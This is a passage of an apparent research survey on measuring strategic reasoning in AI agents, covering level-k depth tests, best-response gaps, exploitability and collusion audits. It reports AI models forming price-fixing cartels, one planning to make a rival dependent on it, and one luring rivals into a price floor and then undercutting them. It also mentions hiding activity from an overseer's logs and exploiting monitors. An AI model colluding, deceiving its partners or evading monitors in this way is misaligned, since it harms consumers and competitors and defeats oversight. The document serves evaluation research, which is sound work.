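Quantal response allows for mistakes by having a player choose action s with probability exp(λu(s)) / Σ exp(λu(s′)), where u(s) is the payoff the player expects from s and the sum runs over all available actions. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at large λ the player almost always takes the best action. If one of two actions has an expected payoff one point higher than the other, the player picks it 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% of the time at λ = 3. Researchers often combine the models, so that players at each level make a quantal response to players at the levels below.

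According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people typically take only one or two steps of reasoning about others, even when they have plenty of time and something to write on.

### Why an action often fails to reveal depth

Inferring a system's level from its guess is risky. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes play the guessing game. A model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, guessed about 0.91, close to the 0.87 that a level-10 player would guess. The same model guessed 44.5 with eight bits per parameter. Teo attributes the low guess to the compression, which rounds off the model's parameters, so the guess is not good evidence that the model performed ten steps of reasoning.

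The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 at every temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). On the usual scale, which starts from the midpoint, this guess is between level 0 and level 1. But 44.44 is also two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model took two steps if it started from the highest possible number. The guess alone is not enough to determine where the model started.

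In some games, players who reason to different depths make identical choices. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a bargaining game that earlier researchers had used to measure depth. Two players each claim part of a pool of items, and each gets what they claimed only if the claims are compatible. Suppose the pool is five apples and three pears, and a level-0 player claims four apples and one pear. A level-1 player does best to claim the remaining one apple and two pears. A level-2 player does best to claim what that leaves, which is again four apples and one pear. Because level-0 and level-2 players make the same claim, no amount of data from this game can distinguish a player who doesn't reason about the other from one who reasons two steps ahead.

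The same difficulty arises when an overseer chooses which logs to read. If there are two logs and the overseer reads log A by default, a level-1 model hides its activity in log B, a level-3 model in log A, and a level-5 model in log B again.

Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a game used for measurement to be *distinguishable* up to some depth K, meaning that a(i) ≠ a(j) for any two different levels i and j between 0 and K. If a game has a finite number of actions, the sequence must eventually repeat one, so there is a maximum depth the game can measure.

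Their own game, Ring 11–20, can measure depths up to 9. Five players sit in a ring. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20, so it picks 17 and earns 27. Level 2 picks 14 and level 3 picks 11. Level 4 jumps up to 18, because against neighbours who pick 11, picking 18 earns 21, while picking 8 earns 18 and picking 20 earns 20.

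| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number picked | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 20 |

In the other three games Zhang and Sarkar used, the right answer changes by the same amount at almost every level, so a model can spot the pattern after two steps and skip the remaining reasoning. The jump in the ring game makes this shortcut detectable, because a model that keeps subtracting 3 picks 8 at level 4, which is not the right answer at any level.

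### Four models, ten depths

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They told each model in the prompt that it was a rational player who wanted the highest payoff, so the results reflect capability more than propensity. Opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct replies ranged from level 1 to level 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's depth. In the other, the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The researchers generated these moves with the quantal response formula after rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

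The games other than the ring were a money-request game, an auction in which losers also pay their bids, and a demand game in which two players try to divide a prize. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first when the opponent was described and then when its depth had to be inferred from moves with the least noise (λ = 10).

| Model | Money request | Auction | Demand | Ring |
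|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

These figures are less precise than the decimals suggest. The researchers ran each combination of game, depth and condition 20 times with the same prompt. When they allowed for this, the error margins for each model's overall accuracy were typically about four times as wide.

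When the prompt specifies how the opponent reasons, Sonnet appears to be by far the weakest model, but at least 91% of its answers in every game were within one level of the target. Zhang and Sarkar used another model to extract each model's written reasoning steps. Sonnet worked out each best response correctly, but its chains of reasoning had the wrong number of steps. It began to fall one level short after target depth 4, where the prompts stopped describing the opponent's thinking in words and only named its level. Sonnet may have played at the named level instead of one above it, in which case its errors came from misreading the prompt and do not show a limit on its depth.

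Much of the collapse in the inferred condition may come from how Zhang and Sarkar marked answers. They counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's most likely move, although the opponent made many other moves. They present the collapse as a failure to work out the opponent's depth of reasoning.

The demand game is the clearest case. Two players each demand a share of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, each player gets their demand. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. Under the formula with λ = 10, a level-1 opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time, 18 about 24% of the time, and lower numbers otherwise. Against this opponent, the marked answer, 18, earns 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5. A model that maximised its payoff, as the prompt asked, would be three levels off the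 target.

The same calculation for the auction usually puts the best bid one above the bid marked as correct. Between 77.5% and 89.5% of the models' auction bids were within one level of the target. In the money-request game, a level-1 opponent makes its most likely move 96% of the time, so the answer marked as correct is also the most profitable one. The models scored above 80% in that game. A score for depth of reasoning can therefore penalise a system for playing well.

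### Revising beliefs during a game

Testing whether a system changes its view of the other players requires a repeated game. Teo used one in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the giver loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains. People start by giving about half their tokens, then give 0.91 fewer each round. Average contributions from Qwen 2.5 rose slightly over the rounds at every model size.

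A player can also reason back from a known last round. Giving makes no sense in round ten, when nobody can reward it later, so it makes no sense in round nine either, and so on back to the start. At all but one temperature, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount even when the prompt announced the final round. Yet it gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level for each type of game rather than computing one from the situation.

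The last-round evidence supports this more strongly than the flat contributions do. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model, and if everyone keeps giving the same amount, even a player that tracks the others has no reason to change its contribution. The Qwen 2.5 models are also small and date from 2024. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

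Opponents that follow a rule make a better test. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs, and compared the results with those of human subjects. The first program usually repeats a move that has just won, and the second usually repeats a move that has just lost. People beat the first by an average of 2.0 wins and the second by 6.4. The models beat the first by 4.5 wins but finished 6.4 wins behind the second, even though a player who has just beaten the second program can win again about 80% of the time by playing the same move. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, finished 20 wins behind the second program.

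A newer model, GPT-5, did much better. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) programmed rock-paper-scissors opponents to play at level 0, 1 or 2 and replaced the names of the moves with letters. People and DeepSeek's chat model scored worse as the opponent's depth increased, while GPT-5 scored better and beat the human average at every depth. A statistical model fitted to the choices placed GPT-5 mostly one level above its opponent at all three depths, but placed people clearly one level above only against level 0. The fit was inconclusive for 45% of rounds, and players who matched their opponent's depth more often did not earn significantly more. Still, GPT-5's results improved against deeper opponents, so "static" is a poor description of it.

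### Famous games and unfamiliar ones

Depth scores can also reflect memory, because the guessing game, rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for this by tripling the stakes when rock meets paper. In equilibrium, players should then choose scissors 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. Many models still played each move about a third of the time, as in the ordinary game. An opponent who always played paper would win two thirds of a point per round from them on average.

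When the researchers changed only the names of the moves, the stronger models (mostly versions of Claude) adapted well, while Mistral Large adapted more slowly and less consistently. Most versions of each match were run only five times, so small differences between models mean little.

Replacing famous games with random, unnamed payoff tables had a bigger effect. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that solved textbook games perfectly. On the random tables, the model's best answer out of four came close to equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. The pessimist's rule, which requires no reasoning about the opponent, came close in 72%, 74% and 28%.

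This is good evidence of recall in one small model but weaker evidence about language models in general, partly because the test required a strict answer format. A larger Qwen model gave a valid answer only 8% of the time. The ability was also easy to teach. After Nie and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter model on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of games with five. An evaluator who relied on the initial 2% result would have badly underestimated what the model could do after a little training.

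Memorisation cannot easily explain the results in Ring 11–20, a game that Zhang and Sarkar invented. Three of their four models still gave the exact answer in 71% to 87% of trials when given the opponent's depth of reasoning. But an invented game stays unfamiliar only until its solution gets into training data. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala (2026) propose generating new games automatically, which would also let evaluators sample from a defined population of games instead of relying on a few favourites.

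### Depth as a threshold

A developer could now set a rule such as "stronger safeguards at depth 3". The models in Zhang and Sarkar's study, including two with around 30 billion parameters, would already exceed that depth, and therefore also the one or two steps typical of people. A higher threshold would not necessarily identify better players.

In the guessing game, the models that judged their opponents correctly did well, whatever their depth of reasoning. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, told five models that they were playing against students, and compared their guesses with those from a classic experiment. The students had guessed 36.7 on average, so the winning number was about 24.5. GPT-4o mini came close, guessing 22.2 on average. Llama 4 Maverick guessed 2.8, which is much closer to equilibrium but would have lost badly. Against audiences at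 game theory conferences, who had guessed 19.0 on average, the winning number fell to 12.7. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest with 15.3, while GPT-4o mini still guessed 21.6 on average.

Measured depth also depends heavily on the prompt. In a version of the game that used one half instead of two thirds, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 16.6 when the prompt said its opponents had low scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 0.1 when it said they had high scores. Level 0 in that game is a guess of 50, level 1 is 25, level 2 is 12.5 and so on, so the model moved from between levels 1 and 2 to almost level 9. People adjust to their opponents too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that the same individuals play the guessing game differently against language models than against other people.

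Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. In a game between an employee who may shirk and an employer who may inspect, Sohail and colleagues asked models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about the human level. The best statistical description of its play changed from trial and error, with no model of the employer, to reasoning about how its choices would influence the employer.

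The wording of a prompt can affect a model's choices even when the game stays the same. Zheng and colleagues found that models cooperated in 16% of choices in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but in 33% when the prompt said that the game would continue with probability zero. The rates for people were 10% and 9%. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* adds that the depth a reasoning model can reach depends on its computing budget and the length of text it can handle. A depth threshold would therefore have to fix the computing budget and the full prompt, including the description of the opponents.

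Zhang and Sarkar nonetheless consider depth of reasoning crucial for safety, because a deeper reasoner can exploit a shallower one and people can reason only to a limited depth. In their money-request game, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for asking exactly 1 less. A person at level 1 asks for 68. A level-2 opponent exploits this by asking for 66 and earns 90, while the person earns 68.

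But a level-3 opponent asks for 64 and earns only 64, and a level-10 opponent asks for 50 and earns 50, which is less than the person gets. The advantage comes from being exactly one step ahead. A system that can reason ten steps deep is dangerous in this game only if it can also recognise that its opponent takes one step, and stop at two. The exploitation argument therefore supports measuring the range of opponents whose depth a system can identify and respond to correctly, more than it supports measuring the system's greatest depth. Against people, a range of two or three steps would usually be enough. Greater depth would matter mainly against other AI systems, including any that a developer uses as monitors.

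No study has yet tied a particular depth of reasoning to a particular harm. Researchers could give the same models a set of games that measure depth and a task in which they try to get past a monitor, and check whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. Without such a comparison, a developer would have no reason to set the cut-off at three steps rather than nine.

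## Measuring strategy with many agents and continuous choices

A score for depth of reasoning can mark a system down for playing well. Evaluators can avoid this by ignoring how a system reasons and measuring what its choices cost it. An agent's best-response gap is how much more it could have earned by switching to its best response while every other agent carried on as before. If v_i(s) is agent i's average payoff when the agents follow the strategies s, then

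gap_i(s) = max v_i(s_i′, s_−i) − v_i(s),

where the maximum runs over every strategy s_i′ that agent i could have used, and s_−i stands for the strategies of the others.

Suppose agents A and B from the booking game both book the morning. A earns 1 but could have earned 3 in the evening, so its gap is 2. B earns 2 and would have earned only 1 in the evening, so its gap is 0. The pair's score is the sum of the gaps, which is 2 here. A sum of zero means that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls this sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get the exploitability of a set of strategies.

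Unlike the paired-games test, the gap gives a number rather than a yes-or-no result, though the number's meaning depends on the game. The gap also works for continuous choices, such as prices.

### Where the gap has a clear meaning

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the payoffs from actual play cancel out of the sum. The rest splits into two parts, each depending on only one player's strategy. A player's part is how far its average payoff against the worst possible opponent would fall short of the value of the game, which is the average payoff that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, that value is 0, so a player whose part is zero cannot lose on average to any opponent. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half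 the rounds and loses a quarter. The first player's part is therefore 0.25, whoever it is actually playing.

That guarantee no longer holds when the players' interests are mixed. Suppose two programs each pick one of two radio channels, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both picking channel 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both picking channel 2. If one program follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both earn 0 and each has a gap of 1, although it is hard to say which of them made a mistake.

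An agent's gap also depends on what its opponent does. When A books the morning, its gap is 2 if B does the same and 0 if B books the evening. Assuming the worst possible opponent doesn't help, because outside zero-sum games the opponent that hurts A most may also hurt itself, which few real opponents would do. A developer who wants a threshold for A alone therefore has to specify A's opponents too.

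### Rankings that depend on the opponents

Many evaluators don't measure the gap and instead play systems against each other. Timbers and colleagues point out that match results give only a relative ranking, and that the mix of agents in the pool can change the order. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. In a pool with one of each, all three win half their games. If the evaluator adds a second copy of B, A's average rises to 57% and C's falls to 43%. If the evaluator adds a second copy of C instead, B comes top, even though no agent has changed how it plays.

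A rating system such as Elo gives each agent one number and predicts results from the differences between these numbers. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because A's number would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

Match results can also understate how weak an agent is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent at Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. The agent lost 0.72 points a game to an opponent that played close to equilibrium, a safe strategy that did not take full advantage of the agent's mistakes. An opponent built to exploit the agent would have won 2.39 points a game on average, slightly more than the 2.37 it could win from a player who chose at random.

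### Searching for the best response

An evaluator can check every alternative in a small table of payoffs. This is impossible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^160 decision points. It is also impossible when actions are continuous, because there are infinitely many alternatives. Unless a formula gives the best response, the evaluator has to search for it and may not find it.

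Timbers and colleagues hold one agent's strategy fixed and train an opponent to play against it. Fixing the strategy turns the game into a single-player problem for the opponent. They train the opponent with reinforcement learning and a tree search, and let it see the probabilities with which the fixed agent chooses its moves. The trained opponent's gain is a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would gain.

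How far the bound falls short is hard to predict. The researchers tested their method on simple poker strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always called, the trained opponent reached 1.61 of a possible 2.33 (in units of the game's larger compulsory bet), while an older method based on a hand-written poker rule reached 2.31. Against a player who chose at random, the trained opponent reached 8.71 of 8.80 and the older method only 5.69. An evaluator who used either method alone would have underestimated one player's exploitability by about a third.

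These poker strategies had a fixed set of bets. For continuous choices, the code published with *ApproxED* (2023) uses a small neural network to generate a reply for each player, then adds up what the players would gain from those replies. The accuracy of the result again depends on how good the replies are.

More players make the search harder still. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents at a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, played without talking. In each test, one trained exploiter played against six copies of the same agent. Agents from two of the researchers' training methods were harder to exploit than one trained by supervised learning when the exploiters were what the researchers call "few-shot", but the comparison was less clear with the best exploiters they could find. So how hard the evaluators searched affected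 which agent looked more robust.

Poor elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, but a poor search for the model's best response has the opposite effect. It makes the measured gap too small, so the model looks closer to perfect play than it is and reaches the safety threshold too early. This error becomes dangerous when a developer uses the same method to show that a monitor is hard to exploit, because a real attacker may search harder than the evaluators did.

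Even an exact exploitability figure doesn't show how hard an agent is to beat. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also recording how much training an opponent needs before it can beat the agent, which would distinguish the two programs.

### Two firms choosing how much to produce

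Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1's profit is (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, and its best response is half of 90 − q₂. Both firms play best responses only when each produces 30. The price is then 40 and each earns 900.

The firms could earn more by coordinating. Their joint profit is highest when they produce 45 in total and sell at 55, with each firm producing 22.5 and earning 1,012.5. But if one firm produces 22.5, the other maximises its own profit by producing 33.75.

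| Outputs | Profits | One-shot gaps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 900 and 900 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 22.5 and 22.5 | 1,012.5 and 1,012.5 | 126.6 and 126.6 | 253.1 |
| 33.75 and 22.5 | 1,139.1 and 759.4 | 0 and 31.6 | 31.6 |

An evaluator who lacked the formula and tried only multiples of ten would conclude that the best reply to 22.5 is 30, which earns 1,125. The evaluator would then report a gap of 112.5 instead of 126.6. The lower figure is a lower bound on the true gap, like the one a trained opponent gives.

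The pair of firms that earns the most gets the worst score on the one-shot gap, and its score improves when one firm cheats the other. This happens because the gap is calculated as if the rival would keep producing 22.5 whatever the firm does. If the firms instead compete every week, and each responds to overproduction by going back to 30 for two weeks, a firm that cheats gains 126.6 once and then loses 112.5 in each of the next two weeks. Provided it gives enough weight to later weeks, its best response to the rival's whole strategy is to keep producing 22.5, and its gap over the repeated game is zero.

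However, two firms that produce 22.5 out of habit leave the same records. Neither would react if the other cheated, so each could earn 1,139.1 every week by cheating, and its gap is large in the repeated game too. Nobody can tell the two pairs apart until one of the firms cheats.

### Forcing a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, forced one of the firms to cheat. Their firms set prices instead of quantities and used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error the value of each action in each situation. Each program chose from 15 prices and stored both firms' prices from the previous round, so its table of values covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. It usually charged the price with the highest value but sometimes picked one at random, and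 it did so less often over time. The researchers gave the programs no information about the market and no instruction to cooperate.

A unit cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price for a single round was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92. The researchers measured how much of the extra profit from monopoly the programs captured, with 0% meaning the profit at the one-round equilibrium and 100% the full monopoly profit. In 1,000 sessions with the main settings, the programs captured 85% on average.

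Once the prices had settled, the researchers made one program cut its price for a single round, then let both programs carry on as they had learned to. The other program cut its price in the next round. For example, it dropped from 1.78 to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable, and the program that made the cut typically lost 3 to 4% of its long-run profit. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering. This makes sense as a punishment, and would not happen if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

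The researchers could read each program's table, so they could also calculate its best response to the rival's whole strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they had settled on. Across all sessions, the average loss from not playing the best response was 0.2% of profit. These programs would score badly on the one-shot gap but were close to perfect on the repeated-game gap. They did this without representing what the rival wanted, because each program treated the rival's last price as one more fact about the market.

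The captured share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. More rivals probably do make coordination harder, but they also enlarge the table, to over 750,000 entries for four firms, and the programs at first had no extra time to explore it. With more exploration, the share for three firms rose to nearly 75%, so part of the apparent effect of adding firms came from less thorough learning.

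### High prices without threats

High prices alone are poor evidence of such a strategy. Calvano and colleagues cite a study by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning programs restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory. Such programs cannot be deterred by punishment, so they had more likely failed to learn the profitable choice. In Calvano and colleagues' own market, programs without memory earned only slightly more than in the one-round equilibrium. Making the programs less concerned about the future reduced the captured share to as little as 16%, and the spacing of the permitted prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 percentage points.

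Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that kept no record of past prices and so could not respond to each other's latest prices. The sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and in 100 runs of a million rounds they mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, higher than the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium. The researchers attribute the high prices to inaccurate estimates, because each program learns as if the market were fixed while its rival is still changing.

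The original result is also disputed. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) reports two objections. Abada and Lambin found that imperfect exploration could produce apparent collusion, and den Boer and colleagues, after examining Calvano and colleagues' programs, did not think the simulations proved that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. The forced price cut is still the best answer to the first objection, since too little exploration would not explain why a program punishes a cut and then stops punishing it. It does not show how often programs would learn this outside a simulation with hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice.

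Prices can also stay high when one seller optimises well and makes no threats. The 2025 paper describes a construction by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller runs a good learning algorithm and the other steers it towards high prices. An evaluator who saw only those prices could easily credit the wrong seller with the strategy.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning programs need so much practice that a firm might go bankrupt while they learned, whereas language models can start at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, in runs of 300 rounds. In each round, each model received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 previous rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The prompt set maximising long-run profit as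 the goal and did not mention collusion or that the rival was a program. The models could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the one-round equilibrium with both prompts. They were higher with the profit prompt, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and profits with that prompt came close to the monopoly level. Models given the profit prompt already answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt added no new information.

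To test whether the models' written plans affected their prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of the 42 runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Across 3,024 such trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average, in a market where the unit cost is 1. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. This experiment is better evidence than reading the plans, but the effect is small, and the replacement also deleted whatever else the agent had written. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

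The evidence that these models punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how closely an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 1.00 lower, the agent's price was 0.10 lower in the next round, and about half of that effect carried over into each later round. With the other prompt, the agent's price was only 0.02 lower in the next round.

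A rough calculation from their demand formula suggests that such a response would not deter a firm from undercutting its rival. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price gains about 7.4 in that round, but loses only about 2.6 over all the following rounds if the rival reacts as the regression predicts. However, the regression describes ordinary play, and the models might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut. They might also keep prices high because they wrongly expect each other to punish a cut, in which case they have a large gap even in the repeated game. Forcing a price cut would help to decide between these explanations.

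In the same experiment, pairs of agents with the profit prompt earned more than pairs with the undercutting prompt. But when Fish and colleagues matched one of each, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its opponent. The agent with the profit prompt also charged less than it did against an agent with the same prompt. Which prompt makes the better strategist therefore depends on the other agents in the market, even though the underlying model is the same.

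In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, 71% of the way from the one-round equilibrium price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 27.19, only 43% of the way from the equilibrium profit of 22.29 to the monopoly profit of 33.75. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices must have varied considerably between firms, rounds or runs. Reporting only the average price would make the model look much better at collusion than its profits justify.

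In markets with several products, even the average price may not reveal the strategy. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had language models choose quantities of more than one good and found that the models divided the market between them.

### When rivals can talk

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, gives models far more freedom in its Vending-Bench tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and its score is the average of five runs. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. In a summer 2026 round, they could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

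Models have repeatedly fixed prices in these tests. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 in the solo version, formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in a later round, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

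The July 2026 round included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Reece (2026), the models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

The best-response gap measures Sol's choice of price but not how it persuaded its rivals. Once the others were charging $2.15, $2.14 was probably close to a best response, so Sol's gap would be small. But the gap takes the rivals' prices as given, and Sol had talked them into those prices. To measure the persuasion, an evaluator would have to count every email as part of Sol's strategy and work out which messages would have earned the most. Nobody can list all the possible messages, and a search would again give only a lower bound.

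Final balances avoid this problem because they include the effects of persuasion, but they also reflect every other influence on the result. According to TechFeed, Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, although Opus 5 led the solo version with an average of $11,182. Sol may have overtaken Opus 5 because it handled rivals better, but the change in order could also be luck, since a difference of $400 in one Arena round is small.

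A model that refused to join a cartel because price-fixing is illegal would also earn less, so the balances reflect propensity as well as capability. Telling the models that the market is a game in which agreements are allowed would make the test a better measure of capability.

### Auditing prices for regret

Regulators usually cannot rerun a market with a forced price cut, so they need a test that works on records. In the United States, as Hartline and colleagues explain, courts now generally require evidence of an express agreement to find firms liable for collusion. Sol's emails might contain that evidence, but two programs that communicate only through prices leave none. Their 2024 paper instead proposes a statistical audit, based on the principle that a seller that approximately best-responds to its market is not colluding.

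The audit measures calibrated regret. It takes all the rounds in which a seller charged a particular price and finds the other price that would have earned the most in those same rounds. It does this for each price the seller used and averages the gains over all rounds:

R = max (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)].

Here p_t is the price charged in round t, u_t(p) is the profit price p would have earned in that round, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. The maximum is over all such rules. This is the one-shot best-response gap, averaged over a seller's history.

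A more common measure, external regret, compares the seller's record only with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass this weaker test. One seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognise buyers who won't pay much, so it charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, matching its rival. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so its external regret is not positive. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

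In the 2025 paper, Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that even without hidden information of this sort, one seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into high prices while both sellers' external regret shrinks towards zero. This can't happen if every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, because their prices then approach a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which shared information may link the players' choices.

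The audit is difficult in practice because the records do not include what would have happened at other prices. The original audit requires a seller to try every permitted price with some small probability and log those probabilities, so that the auditor can give more weight to rarely tried prices. The refined version lets sellers leave out some prices, but the auditor then assumes the most damaging sales figures that the data allow for those prices.

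Both versions need a lot of data. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is ln(2k²/α) × 2(kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)², where k is the number of prices, P the highest price, r the permitted regret, α the chance of error and m the smallest probability with which the seller uses any price being tested. With ten prices up to 1, a permitted regret of 0.01, a 5% chance of error and a minimum probability of 1%, that is about 170 billion rounds. The formula covers the worst case, and the simulations gave usable estimates with a million rounds. Still, the researchers recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

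The audit is a poor measure of strategic ability because skilled strategists can fail it. Hartline, Long and Zhang deliberately treat an equilibrium sustained by punishment as collusion, so the two firms producing 22.5 would fail with a regret of 126.6 each, however well they had learned to deter each other. A seller that sets its prices badly for no reason also fails. Regulators can accept this, because firms have little excuse for using a pricing program that doesn't optimise. It would be unacceptable for a safety team, because high regret could come from either a skilled long-term strategist or a system with no strategy.

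The audit also covers only one stretch of behaviour, not the program behind it. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a colluding program and an honest one, and the honest one runs, the seller passes. The audit therefore doesn't test whether the seller could have colluded, which is what a capability threshold is about.

Finally, a seller's regret depends on its profit from each sale, and the auditor may not know the seller's costs. The audit therefore uses whichever cost in a plausible range gives the seller the lowest regret. In the simulation with memoryless sellers, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail at its true cost but pass at the assumed one.

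In the quantity example, the colluding pair's output of 22.5 each would be the ordinary one-shot equilibrium if each unit cost 32.5 instead of 10. An auditor who considered that cost plausible would find no regret at all. Hartline, Wang and Zhang recommend investigating which costs are reasonable for the industry. Invoices can help establish those costs, but an evaluator who does not know what an AI system is trying to achieve has no comparable record to check.

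## Strategic behaviour when a system has several objectives

Every test described so far assumes that the agent's payoffs are known. That is reasonable in a laboratory game, where the evaluator chooses them. A deployed language model, however, has to help its user, follow its developer's rules and keep its costs down, and usually nobody knows how much weight it gives each objective relative to the others. If such a model makes an odd move, it may be a poor strategist or a good one whose weights the evaluator has not guessed.

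### One booking, several explanations

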